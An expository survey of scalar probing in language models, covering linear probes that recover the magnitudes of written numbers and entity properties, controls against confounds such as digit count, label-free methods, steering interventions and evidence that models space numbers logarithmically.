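# Probing language models for magnitudes and ratios, with and without labels

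## Quantities, hidden states and probes

Scalar probing is a method for measuring a quantity inside a language model. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to strings of text, and it computes long lists of internal numbers as it processes a sentence. A probe is a small function fitted to these numbers to test whether they encode a quantity, such as the size of "580", the ratio of two prices or the chance that a die lands on six. Researchers check how closely the probe's output matches the true value. The probe leaves the model unchanged. "Scalar" means that the target is a single number rather than a category such as noun or verb. Most scalar probes learn from labels, which are the known values of the quantity in a set of training examples. Label-free probes instead use relations that the quantity must satisfy, or the structure of the internal numbers alone.

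Probing is interesting partly because a model's written answers can be less accurate than its hidden states would allow. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found small models that picked the larger of two numbers written in different ways only 50–70% of the time, while linear probes on the same models were right over 90% of the time.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

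A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. The LLaMA-2 models that Zhu, Dai and Sui studied in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) split a large number into single digits, so 5678 takes four tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector, and a stack of layers then transforms that vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer.

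*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) probes Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 entries each. The model produces one hidden state per token at each layer, so even a short question yields hundreds, and a probing study has to choose among them. For a written number, researchers usually choose the last token, because at any earlier position the model has not yet processed the whole numeral. For a property of two numbers, such as which is larger, the last token of the prompt is the natural choice. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at every layer and compare the results.

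A complication specific to numbers is that the same digits, such as 911, can stand for a quantity or just a string. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models' representations entangle the two.

### Two kinds of linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying what individual layers contribute. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state $h$ and adds a constant, giving the output $w \cdot h + b$. When the target is a number, the standard way to choose the weights is ridge regression. Given $n$ training examples with hidden states $h_i$ and labels $y_i$, it solves

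$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises wrong predictions. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which is the regularisation referred to in the discussion of overfitting below. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, and Yuchi and colleagues set it to 1. Neither value means much by itself, since the effect of the penalty depends on how large the hidden-state entries are. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) more carefully tries a range of values and chooses among them by cross-validation within the training set.

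For a yes-no property, such as whether $a$ is larger than $b$, the probe is a logistic regression. It passes the weighted sum through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result $p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)$ as the probability of "yes". With labels of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the fit minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

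where a smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger penalty.

Probes are kept simple because a sufficiently powerful function could compute the number 580 from almost any faithful record of the text "580", so its success would be little evidence about the model. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, compares this to an encrypted document that contains an address but in a form the reader can't use. On this view, a probe measures usable information, meaning what a restricted class of functions can extract, and a network that makes a property easy to extract has in some sense learned it. Linearity is a reasonable restriction because the model's next layer also begins with linear operations. That layer could therefore extract any value that a linear probe can, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

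### Order, interval and ratio

"The probe recovers the quantity" can mean several things, each with a name in measurement theory. On an ordinal scale, only the ranking matters. A probe for order can distort the true values as long as larger things get larger outputs, and the appropriate test is the share of pairs it orders correctly.

On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero point and the size of a step are conventions, as with degrees Celsius. On such a scale, the probe's output must be a linear function of the true value $x$, $\alpha x + \beta$ with $\alpha$ positive. The Pearson correlation, which several studies report, tests for this linear relationship, because adding a constant to the output or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged.

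On a ratio scale, such as length, price or count, zero means none of the quantity, so "twice as much" makes sense. Only the choice of unit is arbitrary. A probe for a ratio-scale quantity has to get the zero right as well as the spacing. For probabilities, even the unit is fixed, because 0 and 1 both have set meanings.

Logarithms turn questions about ratios into questions about differences:

$$\log_2(a/b) = \log_2 a - \log_2 b .$$

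The left side is the log-ratio, and the two terms on the right are log-magnitudes. If a probe's estimates of log-magnitude are all off by the same constant, the error cancels in the subtraction and the ratios are correct. An error in scale does not cancel, so a probe that outputs twice the true log-magnitude turns a ratio of 3 into a ratio of 9. Good ordering, or even a near-perfect correlation, therefore doesn't show that a probe has recovered ratios.

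### Logarithms and the size of an error

Most probing studies of number size fit $\log_2 x$ rather than $x$. Zhu and colleagues, who used numbers two to ten digits long, cited numerical stability as their reason for doing so. With raw values, a 1% error on five billion is an error of fifty million, and squaring it in the loss makes errors on two-digit numbers negligible by comparison. In log space, a 1% error adds the same amount to the loss at every size.

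Errors in log space need converting back. Suppose the probe's output is 0.1 too high. The implied number is then $2^{0.1} \approx 1.072$ times the true one, a relative error of about 7%. If the output is 0.1 too low, the implied number is about 0.933 times the true one, or 6.7% too small. An error of 1 is a factor of two. Yuchi and colleagues define median relative error by taking the median of the absolute errors in log space and converting it in this way:

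$$\text{RE} = 2^{\,\operatorname{median}|\hat y - \log_2 x|} - 1 ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the probe's output. The formula counts an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor as equally bad. Being a median, it also ignores how large the worst half of the errors are.

The other common measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in the target that the probe accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2} ,$$

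with $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0. On new data the score can go negative.

When the targets cover a wide range, a probe can have a high R-squared and still make large relative errors. For example, if numbers are divided evenly among lengths from two to ten digits, as in the data of Zhu and colleagues, and are uniformly random within each length, a probe that used only the number of digits would reach an R-squared of about 0.99 with a median relative error of about 58%. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report how often the prediction falls within 1% of the true number, which requires an error below about 0.014 in log base 2.

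These figures mean little unless they come from held-out data, examples not used to fit the probe. Yuchi and colleagues split 11,200 comparison problems into 8,000 for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. They chose the best layer using the validation set so that the choice would not inflate the test score.

### How a probe can fit labels that mean nothing

A linear probe on a hidden state with $d$ entries has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. To fit $n$ training examples perfectly, it must satisfy $n$ equations, $w\cdot h_i + b = y_i$. If $d$ is at least $n$ and the hidden states are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The same is true of yes-no labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) states a theorem to this effect for linear models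 with more parameters than data.

Some probing studies have fewer examples than dimensions. Sahoo and colleagues used 750 examples in 5,120 dimensions, and *Before the Choice* (2026) used 2,625 in 5,376. The ridge penalty makes arbitrary labels harder to fit, because fitting them tends to require large weights, but a probe with a weak penalty can still nearly memorise them.

Held-out data can show that a model fits its training set without generalizing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier on random labels from ten categories. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on new ones, about the 10% expected by chance. Similarly, in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 two-layer probes fitted their training sets well, but 426 of them failed on test data.

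Too little training data can also make information seem absent when it is present. In *Before the Choice*, the probe's score on a control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 852.

### Controls

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it again. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this with 1,000 hidden states from each of three vision-language models. Accuracy on held-out data never exceeded 0.53 at any layer with shuffled labels, while probes trained on the real labels peaked at 0.99 or higher. For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels ten times and reported how much lower the real probe's error was, as a proportion of the control's error.

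Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harsher version. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can then succeed on held-out sentences by recognising words it saw in training. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, even though their scores on the real tags were nearly equal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that success on the random task must come from the probe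 itself. This objection has some merit, because hidden states do identify words, and the random task requires nothing more.

A control task for number probes has to match the length of the numbers. Zhu and colleagues had the probe predict an unrelated random number with as many digits as the numbers in the question, so any gap between real and control performance reflects more than digit count. A text-only control, such as the one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), fits the predictor to character sequences instead of hidden states. This is a demanding comparison for numerals because the characters spell out the value. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reduces the dimensionality of the probe's input to limit how much it can memorise, then checks whether it is still accurate.

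Shuffling cannot detect that a probe relies on a real but irrelevant feature of the data. Sahoo and colleagues trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning and got 100% accuracy in cross-validation. But each type came from its own dataset, with its own format. When they removed the linear traces of dataset, option count and response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is roughly chance. They conclude that format explains the whole result. That goes a little too far, because removing the traces of dataset was bound to remove those of reasoning type as well. The same overlap means that the original 100% was not evidence that the probes had detected reasoning type.

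The remedy is to test probes on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs. For numbers, this means using new prompt wordings, notations and ranges. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes fitted to decimals transfer poorly to scientific notation. For ranges, a probe trained on numbers of up to six digits can be tested on eight-digit numbers. A probe that has memorised the values of familiar numerals has no stored values for the longer ones.

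All of these controls concern what is present in the hidden state. An intervention asks whether the model uses it. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state during processing,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert} ,$$

and observes whether the output moves as predicted, for instance towards a larger number. Pushing hard in any direction disturbs a model, so the comparison has to include random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues tried 20 of them, and their p-value of 0.286 means that five did at least as well as the direction under test.

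### Three meanings of "without labels"

In some studies, the researcher supplies no correct values but builds the inputs by hand. For example, the probe might receive "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails", with the requirement that its two outputs sum to one. Two inputs that differ only in the event they assert form a contrast pair. Building the pair requires human knowledge, because the researcher must know that exactly one of the two events will happen.

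Other probes take their labels from the model's own answers. Zhu and colleagues trained one of their probes to predict the sum that the model produced, right or wrong. This method needs no answer key, but its targets include the model's mistakes. The probe is therefore poorly suited to finding a correct value that the model represents internally but does not output.

In the strictest sense, "without labels" means using no supervision beyond the hidden states. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the direction along which a collection of hidden states varies most, but that direction may not represent the quantity of interest. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that labels derived this way were linearly predictable from features of the input, so they may have reflected little more than the text itself.

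Even a successful label-free method may not determine the sign or the unit. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so "larger" and "smaller" may be swapped. Similarly, the outputs $p$ and $1-p$ for a contrast pair still sum to one if they are swapped. The additivity constraint, which requires the value of a whole to equal the sum of the values of its non-overlapping parts, holds for any multiple of a correct probe, including one that always outputs zero and so carries no information. Fixing the total at one settles the unit for probabilities. Log-magnitudes have no such total, and a probe that recovers them up to an affine function needs two known numbers to fix the offset and scale. If only ratios are needed, one pair with a known ratio other than one is enough to fix both the scale and the sign.

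## Linear probes for the value of a written number

The name "scalar probing" comes from *Do Language Embeddings capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether a model's representation of a noun such as "wedding ring" contains the object's typical mass, length or price. The prompt gives no figure, so any information about these quantities has to come from the model's training. Later studies probed for facts about named people and places, and then for the values of numbers written in the prompt, where the correct value is always known.

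### From the mass of a dog to the birth year of Karl Popper

Zhang and colleagues took their labels from a dataset of measurements found in web text. A dog can weigh 5 kg or 50, and a "crane" can be a bird or a machine, so each noun had a distribution of values. They sorted the values into 12 logarithmically spaced buckets, so the task was to predict an order of magnitude. They put each noun into a short sentence ("The X is heavy"), ran it through a language model (BERT or ELMo), and fitted two kinds of linear probe. One predicted the whole distribution over buckets, and the other the logarithm of the median value.

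With BERT, the distribution probe chose the right bucket for 42% of lengths, 33% of masses and 33% of prices. A baseline that ignored the noun scored 24%, 15% and 24%. Perfect scores are impossible because the values for a given noun vary, and guesses drawn from the true distribution would score 57%, 54% and 48%. The best models scored roughly halfway between the baseline and that ceiling.

The regression probe barely beat the baseline on masses and didn't beat it on lengths or prices. But with BERT, it matched 71% of human judgements about which of two objects is bigger or heavier, compared with 49% for the distribution probe. So it ordered objects fairly well while often putting them in the wrong bucket. The scoring may explain part of the discrepancy, since the regression learned medians and the bucket test used the most common value.

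Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied larger models and properties of named entities, such as Karl Popper's birth year. For each of six properties, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places, took the hidden state at the last token of the name, and used the model's own answer as the label. They fitted the probes by partial least squares, which compresses the hidden state into a few directions that vary with the labels, then predicts from those directions alone. In Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 entries, seven directions gave an R-squared of 0.91 for birth year. The other properties reached at least 0.79, except elevation at 0.43, while probes fitted to shuffled labels failed.

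They then intervened, adding multiples of a single direction to the hidden states in five neighbouring layers. Without the edit, the model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. As they pushed further along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Other directions had less regular effects. Pushing backwards along the direction most correlated with birth year produced 1619, but pushing harder produced 1888.

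The spacing was also poor for population. The model normally gave 40,000 for the German town of Zittau, but moderate pushes raised this to 1.3 billion and stronger ones to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model was defaulting to familiar figures, the populations of China and the Earth. Stronger pushes still gave larger answers, but equal pushes didn't produce even roughly equal differences or ratios.

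Across 100 held-out entities per property, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population, and 0.88 for elevation, which had by far the worst probe fit. Probe fit is therefore a poor guide to how well an intervention will work.

The directions were not specific to their properties either. In Llama 2 13B, the population direction shifted birth years more consistently (0.76) than populations (0.65). Real correlations between the two can hardly explain this. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that models share some generic small-to-large directions across properties, and that the 13B model has more specific ones than the 7B model. Their evidence for the second claim is weak, because they give a mean effect of 0.85 on the targeted property in the 13B model, but the nine values in their results matrix average about 0.74. Using 0.74,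 the gap between intended effects and side effects is about 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.13 in the 7B model.

Later work extended both findings. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found that similar directions affect comparisons such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". Editing them changed Llama 3 8B's yes-no answers more often than editing random directions did, though the advantage was small for latitude, where the model was close to guessing. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, found that a probe trained on the year a person's career began predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. A probe can evidently track a property correlated with the one it was trained to predict. For written numbers, the number of digits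 is closely correlated with the value.

### The addition experiments

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, by Zhu and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in conference proceedings in January 2025. Every prompt has the form "Question: What is the sum of {a} and {b}? Answer:". The two numbers in a problem have the same length, and the dataset has 1,000 problems for each length from two to ten digits, or 9,000 in all. The problems were split at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The models were LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, without fine-tuning.

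At every layer they fitted three ridge regressions. The first predicts $\log_2 a$ from the hidden state at the last digit of $a$, and the second predicts $\log_2 b$ from the hidden state at the last digit of $b$. The third predicts the logarithm of the model's own answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes it.

Correlation and R-squared for the input numbers were high from the first layer on and dropped slightly in the late layers. Plots of individual predictions for LLaMA-2-7B differ more between layers than those scores do. At layer 0, numbers of the same length receive nearly the same prediction, so the plot consists of horizontal bands. By layer 10, the bands have merged into a line close to the true values. At layer 30, the line is noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines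 the estimate in later layers.

Probes fitted at tokens after the numbers could still recover $a$ and $b$, though less accurately at the last token of the prompt. Results on subtraction problems were similar. The 13B model was no better than the 7B model from the same family, but Mistral-7B did better on every probing measure and on the sums themselves.

### What "linearly" means

The title could suggest that the number itself is a linear function of the hidden state. What the probe fits is the logarithm:

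$$\log_2 x \approx w\cdot h + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \approx 2^{\,w\cdot h + b}.$$

Moving the hidden state a distance $s$ in the direction of $w$ raises the probe's output by $s\lVert w\rVert$ and multiplies the implied number by $2^{s\lVert w\rVert}$. The factor is the same whether the starting number is 50 or five billion. If the raw value were linear in the hidden state, the same step would add a fixed amount.

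Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes with a hidden layer of 256 units to check whether a linear function was enough. These probes had no clear advantage in mean squared error, which supports the claim that the log-magnitude is at least nearly a linear function of the hidden state.

Zhu and colleagues used $\log_2 x$ as the target in all their experiments, so they did not compare it with a raw target. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, nevertheless says they found that linear targets work better than logarithmic ones. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) directly investigates the separate question of how the model itself spaces numbers.

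### Approximate and exact recovery

The probes recover numbers only approximately. On every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true number, even where the correlation was nearly perfect.

A 1% margin is generous for long numbers. For a number near five billion, it allows an error of 50 million in either direction. The probe's output would have to be within about $1.4\times 10^{-10}$ of the true logarithm to identify such a number exactly. An error below 1% guarantees the right integer after rounding only for numbers up to about 50.

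Approximate values can still be useful. The models' accuracy on the addition problems fell sharply at six digits, and their wrong answers could be far off. Zhu and colleagues converted the probes' estimates of $a$ and $b$ back into numbers and added them. The totals were rarely exact but were much closer to the correct sum than the models' written answers. This is as expected, because if each estimate is within a few percent, so is their total.

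Zhu and colleagues suggest that precision is missing either because the models store numbers imprecisely or because they store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The 256-unit probes did no better, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but they had the same target, the overall log-magnitude, and only 7,200 training examples. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) instead targeted the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. Linear probes did poorly, but other probes were highly accurate in the deeper layers at recovering the digit that the model would output. Periodic codes may hold the missing precision, and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports very accurate recovery of integers from embeddings with wave-like patterns.

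### Could digit count produce the fit?

The number of digits is easy for a model to represent. LLaMA-2 uses one token per digit, and every prompt starts with the same words, so the position of the last digit of $a$ reveals the length of $a$ and also of $b$, which has the same length.

Length alone is enough for the R-squared of about 0.99 mentioned earlier, and a short calculation shows why. Write each number as $x = u\cdot 10^{n-1}$, where $n$ is its length and $u$ is uniform between 1 and 10. If a probe predicts the average log-magnitude for each length, its errors come entirely from $u$, and their mean square is the variance of $\log_2 u$, about 0.72. The variance between lengths is much larger, because each extra digit adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ to the target and there are nine equally common lengths:

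$$(3.32)^2 \times \frac{9^2-1}{12} \approx 73.6 .$$

This gives

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{0.72}{73.6 + 0.72} \approx 0.990 ,$$

and a correlation of about 0.995. The same calculation works for a probe that also has access to the leading digits:

| Information available | Mean squared error (log base 2) | R-squared | Within 1% of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.72 | 0.990 | about 1% |
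| Length and first digit | 0.017 | 0.9998 | about 11% |
| Length and first two digits | 0.0002 | 0.999998 | over 80% |

An R-squared of 0.99 on this dataset therefore doesn't show that a probe has recovered anything except the number's length. The other two measures are far more informative because they vary a lot between rows. Zhu and colleagues' linear probes never got half their predictions within 1%, so they did worse than predictions made from the length and the exact first two digits would.

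At layer 0, the probes seem to rely mostly on the number's length, since the horizontal bands are what a digit-counting probe would produce. For later layers, the main evidence that the probes use more than length comes from a control with random numbers of the same length. Probes for $a$ and $b$ had consistently lower error than this control. At positions before $b$ appears, the probe for $b$ performed about as well as the control, which is expected if the method works, since the model has no information about $b$ yet beyond its likely length.

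In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues held length constant by using only problems with eight-digit numbers and probing at each digit for the value so far. At the third digit of 12345678, for example, the target is 123. All targets at a given position have the same length, so digit count can't explain any of the variation among them. Correlation and R-squared stayed stable across positions, but the share of predictions within 1% fell as the targets got longer.

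Cacioli compared the two explanations differently, by measuring the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variance in those distances and digit count for 8–15%. One of the models, Llama 3, represents 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens, so token count can't explain its result. The numbers have at most four digits, so the results are only weak evidence about ten-digit numbers.

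These results rule out digit count as the full explanation, at least in the middle layers, but the probe could still be using something cruder than a general representation of size. It could combine separate traces of the length and the leading digits, and its output would look much like log-magnitude. Results on mixed notation make this plausible. Yuchi and colleagues found that a probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R-squared of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had 0.34 on decimals. In scientific notation the exponent, which comes last, gives the order of magnitude, while in a plain whole number the length does. If both probes had found a representation of size shared by the two notations, they should have transferred better. A single probe trained on both did reach 0.998, but with thousands of dimensions it might do so by adding two notation-specific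 signals.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

The third probe, for the model's own answer, also had high correlation and R-squared. At first sight this means that the model has computed the sum by the last token of the prompt. But a linear probe could get the same score without the sum being there. For any positive $a$ and $b$,

$$\log_2(a+b) = 1 + \frac{\log_2 a + \log_2 b}{2} + \log_2\cosh\!\left(\frac{\ln(a/b)}{2}\right).$$

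The last term measures how unequal the two numbers are. Because they have the same number of digits here, neither can be ten times the other, so the term lies between 0 and 0.8. A probe that averages the two log-magnitudes and adds a suitable constant is therefore off by at most 0.4, and its R-squared is above 0.99 whenever the model's answers are correct. Both input values can still be read at the last token, though less accurately, so a probe there could compute this average. Zhu and colleagues ran the random-number control only for $a$ and $b$.

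Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, gives better evidence that the last token holds a computed result. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on four-digit additions, replaced $a$ with 9999 in a second run, and copied hidden states from the second run into the first, one position at a time. Before layer 14, copying the states at the digits of $a$ changed the answer a great deal, while copying the state at the last token had almost no effect. After layer 20, the reverse was true. Information that determines the answer therefore reaches the last token between layers 14 and 20, but copying a whole hidden state can't show whether that information is a linear code for the sum.

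The same experiment suggests that the linear code for the input numbers could be a by-product that plays little part in the addition. At the last digit of 5678, the probe reads the value of the whole number. If the model used that value to add, then copying in the state from the last digit of 9999 should make it add 9999. In Zhu and colleagues' example, 5678 + 1234, the patch changed the answer from 6912 to 6913, the correct result for 5679 + 1234. Patching the first digit gave 10912, the result for 9678 + 1234, so each patch replaced only one digit. They also found that patching the words after a number had almost no effect, even though the probe could read the number's value there. They conclude that the model mostly stores these values without using them.

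### Changing the answer by adding a vector

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the linear code affects the model's output. At every generated token, they added a vector of length 2, in the direction of the probe for the model's answer, to the hidden state in six consecutive layers of Mistral-7B. They counted an intervention as a success if the model then gave a larger number than before.

Intervening in layers 14 to 19 worked best, succeeding in 73% of 1,000 interventions, far above the baseline of adding a scaled copy of the hidden state itself. With five layers instead of six, the best rate was just under 70%. Interventions in early layers tended to turn the output into gibberish, and those in late layers left it unchanged. For 2936 + 3519, for instance, intervening in the last group of layers still gave the correct 6455, while layers 14 to 19 gave 12515. Subtracting the vector to get smaller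 numbers showed a similar pattern across layers, so it can't simply be that any disturbance makes answers larger.

The result is good evidence that the direction influences the answer, but the measure of success is lenient because it counts any larger number, however wrong. If the model used the logarithmic code as the probe reads it, adding a fixed vector should multiply every answer by the same factor. Zhu and colleagues did not report these factors, so the 73% measures only whether the answer increased.

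They did try to make the model output a particular number. For a desired change $\delta$ in the probe's output, the smallest vector that produces it is

$$\delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2} ,$$

since its product with $w$ is exactly $\delta$. After they added this vector, the probe would have read the new value, yet the model continued to give its original answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the addition pushed the hidden state out of the region that the model normally uses, and that a rotation might work better. It is also possible that the probe's direction only partly overlaps with whatever the later layers use to write the digits. In that case a large push would often increase the answer, as it did, while a calculated one would miss its target.

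## Whether models store numbers on a logarithmic scale

Zhu and colleagues chose a logarithmic target before fitting their probes, so the probes' success does not establish how the models space numbers. On an evenly spaced scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 510 and 520, but on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 500 and 1,000, because both pairs have the same ratio. The logarithmic scale is one of many compressed scales, on which equal differences take up less space as the numbers grow.

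### Finding a number line with and without labels

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh and colleagues reduced each hidden state to a single number in two ways and examined the spacing of the results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels, finds the direction $v$ along which the hidden states vary most:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ \sum_i \left(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\right)^2 ,$$

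where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. PCA finds magnitude only if magnitude happens to be the main way in which the hidden states differ.

Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction whose output varies most strongly together with the labels $y_i$. With one component, the solution is a weighted sum of the hidden states,

$$w \propto \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(h_i-\bar h) ,$$

so the labels determine the direction. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the raw numbers as labels, not their logarithms, which matters a lot when the numbers cover several orders of magnitude. For 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the weights $y_i-\bar y$ are about −2,768, −2,678, −1,778 and +7,222. The resulting direction mostly separates the largest number from the other three.

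They drew their test numbers from clusters around powers of ten (1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on). Each prompt gave three examples of a number followed by an equals sign and the same number, then the test number and a final equals sign. They took the hidden state at that last sign and kept only the numbers that the model copied correctly.

To measure compression, they averaged the outputs within each cluster and fitted the gaps between successive averages to $\alpha\beta^i$, so that each gap is $\beta$ times the one before. The clusters lie around powers of ten, so a linear scale has gaps of roughly 90, 900 and 9,000 and a $\beta$ of 10. A logarithmic scale has equal gaps and a $\beta$ of 1, and a $\beta$ below 1 means even stronger compression. A power law $x^k$ falls between linear and logarithmic, with $\beta = 10^k$.

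### Results by model

The table gives PCA results from the layer where one direction explained the largest share of the variance, and PLS results from the layer with the highest R-squared. The rank correlations measure how well the outputs preserve the true order.

| Model | PCA layer | PCA rank correlation | PCA $\beta$ | PLS layer | PLS rank correlation | PLS $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
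| LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 17 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 7 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.14 | 4 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 6 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

PCA put the numbers nearly in order in five of the six models, using a direction that accounted for 31–60% of the variance. In those five, $\beta$ was between 0.54 and 1.33, close to the logarithmic value and far from 10. PCA failed in Llama 3.1 8B, where the main direction accounted for 48% of the variance but had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with size. PLS reached 0.93 in the same model three layers later, so the largest source of variation at layer 1 was probably something other than magnitude.

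AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression, because they treat any $\beta$ above 1 as preserving the original spacing. But an evenly spaced scale would give 10, so the PLS values between 1.15 and 4.65 also indicate compression, though less than PCA does. Mistral-7B is the one exception, and its standard deviation of 8.28 makes its value hard to interpret. Using raw numbers as labels is also likely to raise $\beta$, since it favours directions that stretch the last gap.

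The near-perfect ordering is less impressive than it looks, because the clusters make it easy to achieve. With equal samples from three to five of these clusters, a projection that reflected only the number of digits would have a rank correlation of about 0.96 to 0.98 with the true values, which is at least as good as almost every result in the table. AlQuabeh and colleagues did not report how well the projections order numbers within a cluster, which would help show whether the projections reflect more than the number of digits.

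A control experiment used random strings of letters whose lengths matched the token lengths of the numbers. With PCA, the order of the strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 in both Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, not far below the figures for numbers, but it was much lower in GPT-2 Large (0.11) and LLaMA-2-7B (0.45). With PLS, letter strings did about as well as numbers in most models. The main direction was more dominant for numbers, as it explained only 16–24% of the variance for letters.

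So PCA alone recovers at least a rough order of magnitude in most of these models, up to an arbitrary sign and unit. However, the inputs were designed to differ mainly in order of magnitude. In ordinary text, the main direction of variation could easily reflect topic or grammar instead.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also applied PLS to birth years and populations that the models recalled from training. For birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was 0.84 and $\beta$ was 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. But birth years don't grow tenfold from one group to the next, so the benchmarks of 1 and 10 don't apply.

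### Comparing linear, logarithmic and power-law distances

Cacioli used distances between whole hidden states, so he didn't have to choose a direction. His study is about Weber's law, the psychological finding that the smallest difference people can detect is proportional to the size of what they are judging. For example, someone who can only just tell 12 from 10 would need about 120 to notice a difference from 100. A logarithmic scale with equal noise everywhere would produce this pattern.

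He put each of his 26 numbers into five sentences, averaged the hidden states, and measured the distance $d$ between each of the 325 pairs. He then fitted three formulas at each layer:

$$d = a + b\,|x-y|, \qquad d = a + b\,|\log x-\log y|, \qquad d = a + b\,|x^k-y^k| .$$

The third is a power law, which is the same as the linear formula when $k=1$. As $k$ approaches zero, it becomes the logarithmic formula, because $x^k \approx 1 + k\ln x$ and $b$ can absorb the factor of $k$.

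At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic formula had an R-squared of 0.83–0.88, compared with 0.14–0.32 for the linear one. The rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.93–0.96 for the logarithmic formula and 0.51–0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic formula fit better at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama and Mistral-7B, with either cosine or Euclidean distance. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, had a weaker logarithmic fit (R-squared up to 0.54 in the middle of that range of layers), but the linear formula never fit better there either.

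The same was true of durations from one second to a year and of lengths from one metre to 1,000 km. But for durations, the power law did better than the logarithm at nine of the 16 layers in Llama and four in Mistral.

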